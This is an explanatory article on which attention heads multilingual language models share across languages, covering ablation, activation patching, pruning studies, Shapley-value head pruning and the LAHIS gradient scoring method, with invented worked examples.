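# Language-general attention heads: which heads multilingual models share across languages, and what disabling them does to generated text

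## Attention heads and what it means for one to be shared across languages

A multilingual language model is a computer program that writes text in many languages. Almost all such models use the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, small units that work in parallel and move information from earlier words to the current one. Aya-23-8B, one of three models that Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) examined in *Focusing on Language*, has 1,024 heads and handles 23 languages.

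A multilingual model processes Korean, Spanish and Hindi text with the same heads, so researchers have looked for heads that matter in every language and disabled them to see how the generated text changes. In this work, "shared across languages" has three meanings, and a head can fit one without fitting the other two.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this procedure fixes the language in advance, so a summary that starts in Hindi can switch to another language at any token.

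Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) describes the vector's path as a "residual stream", in which it passes through a stack of layers, commonly 12 to 96 or more, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The main parts of a layer are the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary by comparing it with the final vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

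Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a large body of text. Any job a head has emerges from training rather than being assigned by a designer, so experimenters have to discover it afterwards.

### What one attention head computes

Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". To predict "are" rather than "is" after "cabinet", a model must bring information about "keys" forward to that position. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

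Each head has three weight matrices of its own, and multiplying a token's vector by them yields three shorter vectors. The query represents what is relevant to the current token, the key is what the head compares with that query, and the value is the content that the head passes on. For the token at position *i*, the head computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

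Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of the current token's query with the key of token *j*: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A high value means a close match. The length of the key vectors is $d_k$, 64 in the original transformer, and dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores, which would slow learning. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights, $\alpha_{ij}$. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head's result $r_i$ is a blend of the three values in those proportions. The sum stops at *i* because the model may not use tokens that come later. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write the same calculation as

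$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In their description, a layer joins the results of its heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one more matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this equals something simpler. Each head can have its own piece of that matrix, which turns $r_i$ into an output $o_h$ of full length, and the layer adds up these outputs:

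$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_h o_h$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector. Each head adds a separate term, so an experimenter can change one term without changing the rest of the layer's sum.

### Gates, ablation and patching

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a multiplier in front of each head's term and set it to 1 or 0. Such a multiplier is a gate, $g$. At 1 it leaves the head alone and at 0 it disables it; Liu and colleagues, whose LAHIS method scores heads by their importance to a language, also allow values in between, which weaken a head, and values above 1, which strengthen it. Disabling a head leaves a gap in the sum, and experiments differ in what they put there. With $s_h$ for the substitute, the head's contribution becomes

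$$\tilde{o}_h = g_h\, o_h + (1 - g_h)\, s_h$$

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change an experiment's result. Both set the gate to 0, but zero ablation substitutes zero, so the head adds nothing, while mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation from one input to the next. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head adds much the same vector whatever the text, and later layers depend on that vector, zero ablation does damage that has little to do with information about the text. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that substituting the average carries less risk than substituting zero of producing internal values that never occur in normal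 operation.

Activation patching uses a third substitute, the output of the same head in a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on another prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value. The experimenter then checks how the probabilities of the possible answers change. If the first prompt was "The Louvre is in", a shift towards "Paris" indicates that the component carries information about the landmark. If it was the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark is the same in both runs, so an effect points to a component that carries information about the language. Ablation cannot separate landmark from language because it removes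 everything the component carries.

Copying a component's output from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one tests whether the component is enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs the component to get the answer right.

Any of these interventions can do harm simply by disturbing the model. Removing a single head usually does little harm. When Michel and colleagues removed each of 96 heads in one part of a translation model, one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. Removing dozens at once can do much more harm. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), disabling 50 randomly chosen heads cut Qwen2.5-7B's average score on mathematics problems in four languages from 24.7 to 13.1 per cent, while disabling 50 heads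 that the study had singled out cut it to 4.2 per cent. The random heads caused a drop more than half as large as the selected ones did, so the full 20.5-point drop cannot be attributed to the selected heads' special role.

In a random-head control, researchers disable the same number of randomly chosen heads and measure how much more disabling the selected heads harms the model's output. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) draws a new random set for each generated text, so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) draws the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, which rules out depth in the network as an explanation for the difference.

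### Three meanings of "shared"

Experimenters usually begin by giving each head an importance score, which estimates how much the model's performance depends on that head. One way to compute the score is to disable the head and measure how much perplexity rises. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

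Suppose a model has four heads and a perplexity of 10 in each of English, German and Hindi. The invented figures below show its perplexity after zero ablation of one head at a time.

| Head disabled | English | German | Hindi | Information the head carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 | The previous word in English, a noun's gender in German, the object of the sentence in Hindi |
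| Head 2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.3 | The name of a person mentioned earlier, in all three |
| Head 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 | Which language the user asked for |
| Head 4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.0 | The gender of the subject, for the Hindi verb |

Judged by importance, a head is language-general if it ranks among the most important for every language tested. Suppose the two highest-scoring heads are 1 and 2 for English, 1 and 3 for German, and 1 and 4 for Hindi. Head 1 is language-general because it is in every set, even though it does a different job in each language. A head that ranks high for one language but is not shared by all is language-specific, so heads 2, 3 and 4 count as specific to English, German and Hindi, although the labels for heads 2 and 3 don't describe what those heads do. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) sorts real heads in this way into English-specific,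 Hindi-specific, language-agnostic and miscellaneous, by masking them and observing which language's performance drops.

The Jaccard index is a common measure of how similar two such sets are. It is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. The index is one third for the English and German sets, which share one head out of three distinct heads in total.

A head can be called shared if it does the same work in each language. Head 2 does, although its importance scores are tiny. Names appear in only a few places in ordinary text, so losing the head barely changes the average. Redundancy can also hide a head's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" components that become active when another fails, and cite a case in which they replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

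Evidence that a head does the same work in two languages has to come from looking at what it does. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. They used patching to find the important heads in each language. Then, for heads that ranked high in two languages, they compared how much attention went to the subject pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the rest of the prompt. Similar attention is good evidence of similar work, but it is not conclusive because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, where a head attends is separate from what information it takes from there and passes on.

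An attention head identified through one task may also contribute to others. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), disabling heads selected for their role in translation also made models worse at judging sentence acceptability and answering multiple-choice questions.

Head 3 is an output-language head, which in each language carries information about which language the model should write in. When it is disabled, the invented model answers a German question correctly, but in English. Perplexity on English text does not change, so a search confined to English would miss the head. Patching distinguishes it from head 2. Copying head 2's output from a Hindi run into a German run about the same person changes nothing, but copying head 3's output makes the model answer in Hindi instead of German.

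Gandikota and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about images. They asked it in one language to name a shape, and replaced the outputs of 16 heads with those from a run with a different shape and a question in another language. The answer changed language in 95.3 per cent of cases but never changed to the other shape. In a translation setting, Lasnier and colleagues looked for heads that carry the target language and heads that carry the meaning of the sentence. In one model, the top 5 per cent of each overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13.

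The term "language heads" can be confusing because papers use it for different things. Lasnier and colleagues use it for output-language heads, as do Gandikota and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues use it for heads that performance in a language depends on.

### What can go wrong in the text

In the mildest failure after disabling heads, the model still writes readable text in the right language, but the text is less accurate or less complete than before. Researchers often measure the quality of summaries with BERTScore, which uses another language model to represent the words of the generated text and a reference text as vectors, then scores how closely the vectors match.

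More severe damage makes the model repeat the same word or phrase over and over, or produce nonsense. Liu and colleagues saw both in some outputs after disabling heads that ranked high in every language. Repetition can occur without language errors. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024), strengthening certain neurons in the feed-forward networks reduced the rate of wrong-language translations by 18.72 per cent but had almost no effect on repetition.

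Two kinds of failure involve the language of the output. Off-target generation is output in a language other than the one required, very often English. Mixed-language output changes language partway through. *OLA* (2026) describes responses to Korean-English queries in which Chinese or Cyrillic script appears partway through, and others in which the language switches within a single word. Bilingual people also alternate between languages, usually on purpose, which linguists call code-switching. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) uses "language confusion" only for unintended switching.

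A small change to a model may be enough to make it switch languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Qwen3-8B, with all its heads working, had a token from another language among its likely next choices. A wrong-language token ranked first in 56.74 per cent of these cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29 per cent. Because intact models already make these errors, an ablation experiment has to count them both before and after the intervention.

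A single quality score can also make different failures look the same. Mistral-7B, with nothing disabled, tends to summarise non-English articles in English, and Liu and colleagues left it out of one of their BERTScore comparisons because those summaries scored artificially low. A competent English summary of a Thai article gets a low score, just as a poor Thai summary would. Distinguishing the two requires a separate language check, and both Liu and colleagues and Lasnier and colleagues used FastText, an automatic text classifier, for this.

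## Pruning experiments on earlier multilingual models

Before researchers looked for shared heads in large generative models, they studied heads in translation systems and text classifiers, usually with a practical aim. Pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a trained model, makes the model smaller and can make it faster. In 2019 Michel and colleagues pruned half the heads of BERT, an English model from Google, which let it process up to 17.5 per cent more examples per second. To prune a model well, researchers need to know which heads it can lose, and between 2021 and 2023 several groups examined whether those heads differ between languages.

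All of these models contain an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. A translation model adds a decoder, which writes the translation token by token and uses cross-attention heads to draw on the encoder's output. BERT has only an encoder. To fine-tune it to classify sentences or label words, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples.

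### Redundant heads in 2019

Michel and colleagues studied an English-to-French translation model that scored 36.05 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Most of the model's layers still worked well with only their best head. The main exception was the last cross-attention layer, where keeping only one of its 16 heads lowered the score by 13.56 points. When they ranked all the heads in each model and removed the least important first, they could remove 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply beyond that.

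Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by training the model during pruning. They put a gate on each head and added a penalty for open gates, so that training closed the gates on heads the model could do without. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to an adjacent word or linking a verb to its subject. But the training also changed the remaining heads, and some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. Ten encoder heads were therefore enough after retraining, but the other 38 may still have contributed to the original model.

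Voita and colleagues found attention heads with similar functions in models that translated English into German and into French. They trained a separate model for each language pair, so this similarity does not show whether a single multilingual model would use the same heads for several languages.

### One translation model with five source languages

Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) studied that question in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, using a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. The model has 96 encoder heads and 48 cross-attention heads. The researchers used only TED talk sentences available in all five languages, 1,771 to rank the heads and 2,137 for testing. Because the content and the English references were the same for every language, they could compare scores between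 languages directly.

They also ranked heads by their attention patterns alone, which took less computation. A head's "confidence", for example, is the largest attention weight it gives at each position, averaged over positions, so a head that usually puts 0.9 of its attention on one word is confident. Two other measures captured how far a head's attention spreads across the sentence and how much attention each source word receives. The three measures picked out partly different heads, but each gave nearly the same ranking for every language. These rankings reflect only how heads distribute attention, and a head can have a striking pattern even if the translation doesn't depend on it.

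Kim and colleagues also measured that dependence directly. They translated the 1,771 sentences with each head disabled in turn, removed the head whose loss lowered BLEU least, and repeated this with the remaining heads until none was left. This takes thousands of rounds of translation for the encoder alone, but it accounts for redundancy, because removing a head reveals the importance of any backup head that can replace it.

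About 30 per cent of the heads could be removed with little loss of quality and no retraining. Removing heads in random order reduced quality more, on average over five orders. Kim and colleagues then compared rankings made for one language with a ranking made for all five together. Pruning by either kind of ranking gave almost the same BLEU scores throughout, and no statistical test found a significant difference (lowest p-value 0.137). That result alone is weak evidence for shared heads, because two different sets of heads could produce similar scores. Together with the similar attention patterns, it supports their conclusion that most of the important heads are the same for all five languages.

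The step-by-step removal also revealed exceptions. One cross-attention head ranked last for Korean but fairly high for the other four languages. Disabling it raised the Korean score by 0.03 and lowered scores for other languages by up to 0.5. An encoder head in the first layer was very important for Korean and unimportant for Spanish. Kim and colleagues did not determine what either head does.

### Rankings of heads in multilingual encoders

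In *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, also from August 2021, Ma, Zhang and colleagues compared head rankings in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two encoders with 144 heads each. They used three tasks, each covering nine languages. The tasks were labeling each word's part of speech, finding names, and picking out details such as the destination in a flight request. For each language, they fine-tuned the model and scored its heads with gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would change if a head's contribution changed slightly.

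The rankings were similar, though how similar depended on the model and the task. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. For parts of speech, it was between 0.67 and 0.87 for every pair of languages in multilingual BERT, and between 0.94 and 0.97 in XLM-R. For names, the lowest correlation in multilingual BERT was 0.38, between Hebrew and Urdu. The training data may partly explain this low correlation, since the Urdu set had 289,741 examples and the Hebrew set had 2,785, and different teams built them.

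Ma and colleagues then removed up to 12 of the lowest-ranked heads and fine-tuned the model again. Scores for identifying parts of speech rose in 88 of 96 comparisons. When they trained on one language and tested on another, the average gain was 0.91 points in multilingual BERT and 1.78 in XLM-R, on a scale of 0 to 100. When the training data included the test language, the gains shrank to 0.15 and 0.17. All these gains somewhat overstate the benefit of pruning, because Ma and colleagues compared the best of up to 12 pruned versions with a single unpruned one, and some of the pruned versions would probably score higher by luck.

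The control experiment supports the rankings less than the correlations do. With English training data, pruning the top-ranked heads of multilingual BERT cut the Japanese part-of-speech score by 22.29 points, while pruning random heads cut it by 1.23. No other language showed a gap close to this size, and in German both losses were 0.64 points. In finding names, again with only English training data, pruning random heads gave a lower score than pruning top-ranked heads in five of the eight languages. Ma and colleagues chose the random heads with a single random seed, and the remaining heads could compensate during fine-tuning after pruning. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how much the intact model relied on its top-ranked heads.

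Random pruning harms some languages more than others. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT*, removed a random half of the heads and fine-tuned the model on English. Accuracy on English tasks fell by about 2 per cent of its original value. Average accuracy over 11 languages fell by about 5 per cent on XNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Languages with little training data lost more accuracy, as did Turkish and Swahili, which build long words from many parts. The effect of disabling random heads in one language therefore can't serve as the control for another.

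Tikhonov and Ryabinin (*It's All in the Heads*, 2021) came closer to testing whether heads do the same work in several languages, because they looked at where heads attend. Their task was to decide what a pronoun refers to. For example, if councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence, "they" could mean the councillors or the demonstrators. They trained a simple classifier on the attention weights between the pronoun and the two candidates, in six languages, and selected the five heads that ranked highest on average out of the 384 in XLM-R Large.

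With only those five heads, a classifier trained on English was right 66.3 per cent of the time in the other languages, compared with 66.7 per cent with all 384 heads and 63.9 per cent with five random heads. Another method needs no training and counts how many heads attend most to each candidate. It was right 65.6 per cent of the time with the selected heads and 56.6 per cent with random ones, a much wider gap. A classifier trained on Chinese did worse than guessing, but the data held only 16 Chinese examples. The results show that these heads' attention contains similar information in several languages. Tikhonov and Ryabinin did not disable any heads, so they did not learn whether the model uses that information.

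### The Shapley value of a head

Adding languages to a multilingual model of fixed size tends to make it worse at all its languages, an effect called interference. Held and Yang (2023), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, suspected that heads specialised in one language's patterns add noise in others. To find these heads, they needed a score that separates helpful heads from harmful ones. The size of a gradient cannot do this, because it is large whenever a head has a strong effect, whether helpful or harmful.

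They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The heads are the members and accuracy is the earnings. Starting with every head disabled, one switches the heads on in some order and notes how much accuracy changes when head *h* joins. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[V(B_\pi \cup \{h\}) - V(B_\pi)\right]$$

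Here $N$ is the number of heads, $B_\pi$ is the set of heads turned on before *h* in the order $\pi$, and $V$ is accuracy minus the accuracy with all heads off.

Take an invented model with two heads, A and B, that classifies sentence pairs in German and Swahili.

| Heads switched on | German accuracy (%) | Swahili accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34 | 34 |
| A only | 70 | 54 |
| B only | 38 | 40 |
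| Both | 64 | 62 |

In German, adding head A first raises the score by 36 points, and adding head B then lowers it by 6. Adding B first raises the score by 4, and adding A then raises it by 26. Averaged over the two orders, A contributes 31 points and B contributes −1, which sum to the full gain of 30, from 34 to 64. The same calculation for Swahili gives 21 for A and 7 for B. On average, A helps in both languages, while B helps in Swahili but slightly hurts in German.

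B's value is negative in German because its output is added to the residual stream even when it isn't useful, and there it interferes with A's contribution. Disabling B would raise German accuracy by 6 points, much more than its value of −1 suggests, because that value is an average that also includes the case where A is off and B improves accuracy.

An exact calculation for XLM-R's 144 heads would require measuring accuracy for 2<sup>144</sup> combinations of heads, so Held and Yang sampled random orders of the heads instead. They ignored combinations with fewer than half the heads on, which brings the estimate closer to a head's effect in a mostly intact model. They also stopped sampling a head once they could be confident whether its effect was positive or negative. The calculation still took several days on one graphics processor and about 100 times as much computation as the gradient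 method.

### What pruning by Shapley value achieved

Held and Yang fine-tuned XLM-R on English alone and estimated each head's value from 512 examples per language. They then removed the heads with negative values, without further training. On XNLI, they removed four to nine heads, and accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average. In part-of-speech tagging, only six of 13 languages had heads with negative values, and all six improved. The table gives some of the results, with the average of ten random draws as the control.

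| Task and language | Heads removed | Accuracy before (%) | After removing random heads | After removing negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English | 4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 85.1 |
| XNLI, Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Parts of speech, Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Parts of speech, Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 62.6 |

The choice of heads mattered, since removing random heads lowered XNLI accuracy in every language but Swahili. However, that choice may not account for all of the 12.4-point gain in Chinese part-of-speech tagging, because removing 18 random heads gave a 5.1-point gain.

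Interference between languages explains less of the improvement than Held and Yang's hypothesis suggests. English also gained a point, even though the model was fine-tuned in English. When they used the English values to choose heads for every language, the average XNLI gain was again about 1.6 points. They attribute most of this gain to one head, the fifth in layer six, which had a negative value in 14 languages and a positive one only in Swahili. Because the head does harm even in English, it looks more like a general fault in the fine-tuned model than a conflict between particular languages. Swahili did not depend on it much either, since accuracy there fell only from 63.4 to 63.3 per cent after pruning by the English values.

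Held and Yang also looked for heads that were valuable in every language, and found four that ranked in the top 20 for all 15. Even one such head would be very unlikely if the rankings were unrelated. The highest-ranked of these heads linked words in one sentence of a pair to near-synonyms in the other, in examples from English, Mandarin, Hindi, Turkish and Swahili. This head may therefore be important in many languages and do the same work in each. The evidence that it does the same work is a handful of attention patterns, and Held and Yang note that researchers dispute how much such patterns explain.

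### Why these results say little about generated text

An encoder with a classification layer returns only a label, so it cannot repeat a phrase, become incoherent or answer in English when the user wrote in Thai. A wrong label for one sentence also has no effect on the next. In a generative model, a wrong token affects those that follow, so a small disturbance can grow over a long answer.

Kim and colleagues used a model that generates text, but only English translations of given sentences. Because its output language is fixed, the experiments could not identify heads that control the language of the output. BLEU also gives only a single quality score, so it cannot distinguish repetition from poorer wording.

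Retraining also limits the comparison. Voita, Ma, Budhraja and their colleagues trained their models during or after pruning, so they measured how well a model can adapt to losing heads. Only the experiments without retraining, by Michel, Kim, Held and Yang, measured what a finished model depends on. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) tested a generative model, Aya-23-8B, but masked only one head at a time, only in the last 12 layers, and used another model to mark answers to reading questions simply as right or wrong.

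## How the LAHIS method scores heads and finds those shared by all languages

Testing heads one at a time takes a great deal of computation in a model as large as Aya-23-8B. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* covered 384 of its 1,024 heads with 500 questions in English and 500 in Hindi, which required 384,000 generated answers. The Language Attention Head Importance Scores (LAHIS) method estimates the importance of all 1,024 heads from one pass through a collection of texts in each language. Liu and colleagues released it in November 2025 and published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They used the scores to identify heads that rank high in every language they tested.

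### The exact score and its cost

The method starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss of a text is the average over its tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a loss of 2.30. If disabling a head raises perplexity from 10 to 16, the loss rises by 0.47.

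Liu and colleagues define the exact importance of head *h* for language *c* as the average rise in loss under zero ablation:

$$I_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_c}\left[L(x;\, g_h = 0) - L(x;\, g_h = 1)\right]$$

Here $X_c$ is a collection of texts in the language, $g_h$ is the head's gate and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. For Aya-23-8B this takes 1,025 runs through each collection, one with the model intact and one for each head, so ten languages would take 10,250.

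### One gradient in place of 1,024 runs

LAHIS avoids these runs by using gradients, as Ma and colleagues did. A head's gradient, $G = \partial L / \partial g_h$, is the slope of the loss at a gate value of 1. A first-order Taylor expansion extends that slope in a straight line:

$$L(g_h) \approx L(1) + (g_h - 1)\,G$$

Setting the gate to 0 gives $L(0) - L(1) \approx -G$. If the gradient $G$ is −0.1, opening the gate slightly further would lower the loss, and closing it would raise the loss by 0.1 according to this linear estimate. A head therefore helps the model predict the text if its gradient is negative and hurts if it is positive. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, gives the gradients for all 1,024 gates in one backward pass through the network.

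Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) had used the same approximation to prune image-recognition networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They took the absolute value of each estimate and found that this gave more accurate pruned networks than keeping the sign. Michel and colleagues applied the method to attention heads, scoring each head by the average of $|G|$. They point out that without the absolute value, a strongly positive gradient on one text can cancel a strongly negative one on another. With the absolute value, however, a harmful head can score as high as a helpful one, which led Held and Yang to use Shapley values.

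### Counting only the texts that a head helps with

Liu and colleagues keep the absolute value but count only texts on which the gradient is negative:

$$\mathrm{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_c}\left[\,\left|m_h \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

Here $m_h$ is the gate, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The paper does not state the gates' starting value. It is probably 1, because 0 would make every score zero and only 1 leaves the model unchanged while its gradients are measured.

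With $m_h = 1$ the formula becomes much simpler. On a text with a negative gradient, $|G|$ equals $-G$ and the condition holds, so the text contributes $-G$. On any other text the contribution is 0. Both cases fit in one expression:

$$\mathrm{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_c}\left[\max(0,\, -G(x))\right]$$

The score is the average estimated rise in loss, with every estimated fall counted as zero. An example with three invented heads and two texts shows how this affects a ranking.

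| Head | Gradient on text 1 | Gradient on text 2 | Average estimated rise in loss | Michel and colleagues' score | LAHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

According to the straight-line estimate, disabling head A would make no difference on average, because it would harm one text as much as it would help the other. Disabling head B would harm both texts, yet LAHIS still ranks A above B. LAHIS ranks the harmful head C last, whereas the absolute value alone ranks C above B.

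LAHIS is the average of the other two scores, since $\max(0, -G) = \tfrac{1}{2}(|G| - G)$. The $|G|$ term measures how strongly the head affects the loss in either direction, while the $-G$ term measures whether the head helps on balance. LAHIS therefore departs from the exact definition of importance even when every straight-line estimate is perfect.

The paper's explanation also differs slightly from its formula. In the explanation, a head's score is the average size of its gradient multiplied by the share of texts on which the gradient is negative. Both methods give 0.2 for head A. But if one head has gradients of −0.6 and +0.2 and another has −0.2 and +0.6, both score 0.2 under the explanation, while under the formula the first scores 0.3 and the second 0.1. The formula is better because it separates a head that mostly helps from one that mostly harms.

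Because falls in loss count as zero, the score also depends on how an experimenter divides the collection into texts. If texts 1 and 2 were a single text of double length, head A's gradients would cancel before the formula discarded the positive one, and its score would be 0, while head B's would still be 0.15. Longer texts therefore favour heads that help consistently.

### What a slope can miss

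A head can be indispensable even when the gradient of the loss with respect to its gate is zero. Turning up the gate has the same effect as scaling up the head's output weights, which training could already adjust. If training has found the best strength for the head, the loss is flat at a gate value of 1, though it may rise steeply further away. Under idealised conditions where the gradient is zero on every example, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives that removing a head increases the loss in proportion to the average squared size of the head's output. LAHIS would give every head a score of zero in that case.

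Real models do not reach this state on every text. Molchanov and colleagues argue that after enough training the gradients average about zero but still vary from example to example, and that their average absolute value measures this variation. If the gradients follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, Michel and colleagues' score is about 0.8σ and the LAHIS score is about 0.4σ, so both methods rank the heads in the same order. The gradients for a single language may not average zero, because training minimises the loss over the whole mixture of languages. For example, a head may be somewhat too weak for Hindi and too strong for English, which would raise its LAHIS score for Hindi.

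The straight line also becomes less accurate over larger changes, and a gate going from 1 to 0 is a large one. With $C$ for the curvature of the loss at 1, the next term of the expansion gives

$$L(0) - L(1) \approx -G + \tfrac{1}{2}C$$

If $G$ is −0.1 and $C$ is 1.2, the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.7. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the same kind of approximation for activation patching and traced most of its error to the network's nonlinear response after the patched component. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first estimate. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and in the example above the score is 6. Correcting for curvature takes one more backward pass, and a version that takes five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

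*AtP* (2024) identifies two ways gradients can miss important components. Positive and negative effects may cancel out, or attention may be saturated, with weights so close to 0 or 1 that only a large change would have an effect.

Some evidence supports the shortcut. Michel and colleagues pruned heads in order of their gradient scores and, separately, in order of the measured effect of removing each head alone. The gradient order was faster to compute and gave better results. However, they measured each head's effect as a change in BLEU or accuracy, which is coarser than a change in loss. Liu and colleagues do not compare LAHIS with exact loss differences. They disable the selected heads as a group, which tests the set but not the rank of each head within it.

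### Few high scores, mostly in the lower layers

Liu and colleagues scored the heads of three models on Wikipedia articles, using hundreds of thousands of tokens per language. They used ten languages for Aya-23-8B: English, Chinese, Hindi, Vietnamese, Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Greek. For Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, they replaced Chinese, Hindi and Spanish with Italian, German and Thai. Llama-3.2-3B officially supports eight languages, so at least two of these ten lacked official support, although its training data covered more than the eight. For Mistral-7B they used English, Spanish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Greek.

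In all three models, a few heads scored high and most scored low. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the lower layers, which process the text first. Liu and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that heads differ more from one another in these layers.

Some of the pattern may come from the scale of the scores. Molchanov and colleagues warn that raw scores vary with a layer's depth, and recommend dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. Suppose one layer has two heads with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and a later layer has two with 0.08 and 0.06. Raw scores rank both heads of the earlier layer first, but after the division both layers have scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Michel and colleagues normalised their scores this way, but Liu and colleagues do not mention doing so. Raw scores have an advantage for their purpose, since all of them estimate a change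 in the same loss, and heads in lower layers may matter more. Ablating a sample of heads at different depths and measuring the exact change in loss would show whether they do.

The pattern may not hold for every model either. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) places the strongest heads of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, in roughly layers 12 to 20 for languages with much or moderate training data, such as English and Hindi, and in layers 28 to 31 for languages with little.

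A high score does not show what a head does. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that heads with very different attention patterns can receive similar gradient scores if their outputs are comparable. Scoring heads on Wikipedia text may also understate the importance of output-language heads. When the model predicts the next token of a Thai article, the earlier tokens already show that the text is in Thai, so a head that carries the user's choice of language is of little use.

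### From ten lists to one

To find language-general heads, Liu and colleagues listed the highest-scoring heads for each language and kept only those on every list. In Aya-23-8B, each list held the top 4 per cent of heads, and about 1 per cent of the model's heads were on every list. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 19 per cent and about 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues do not give these figures for Mistral-7B.

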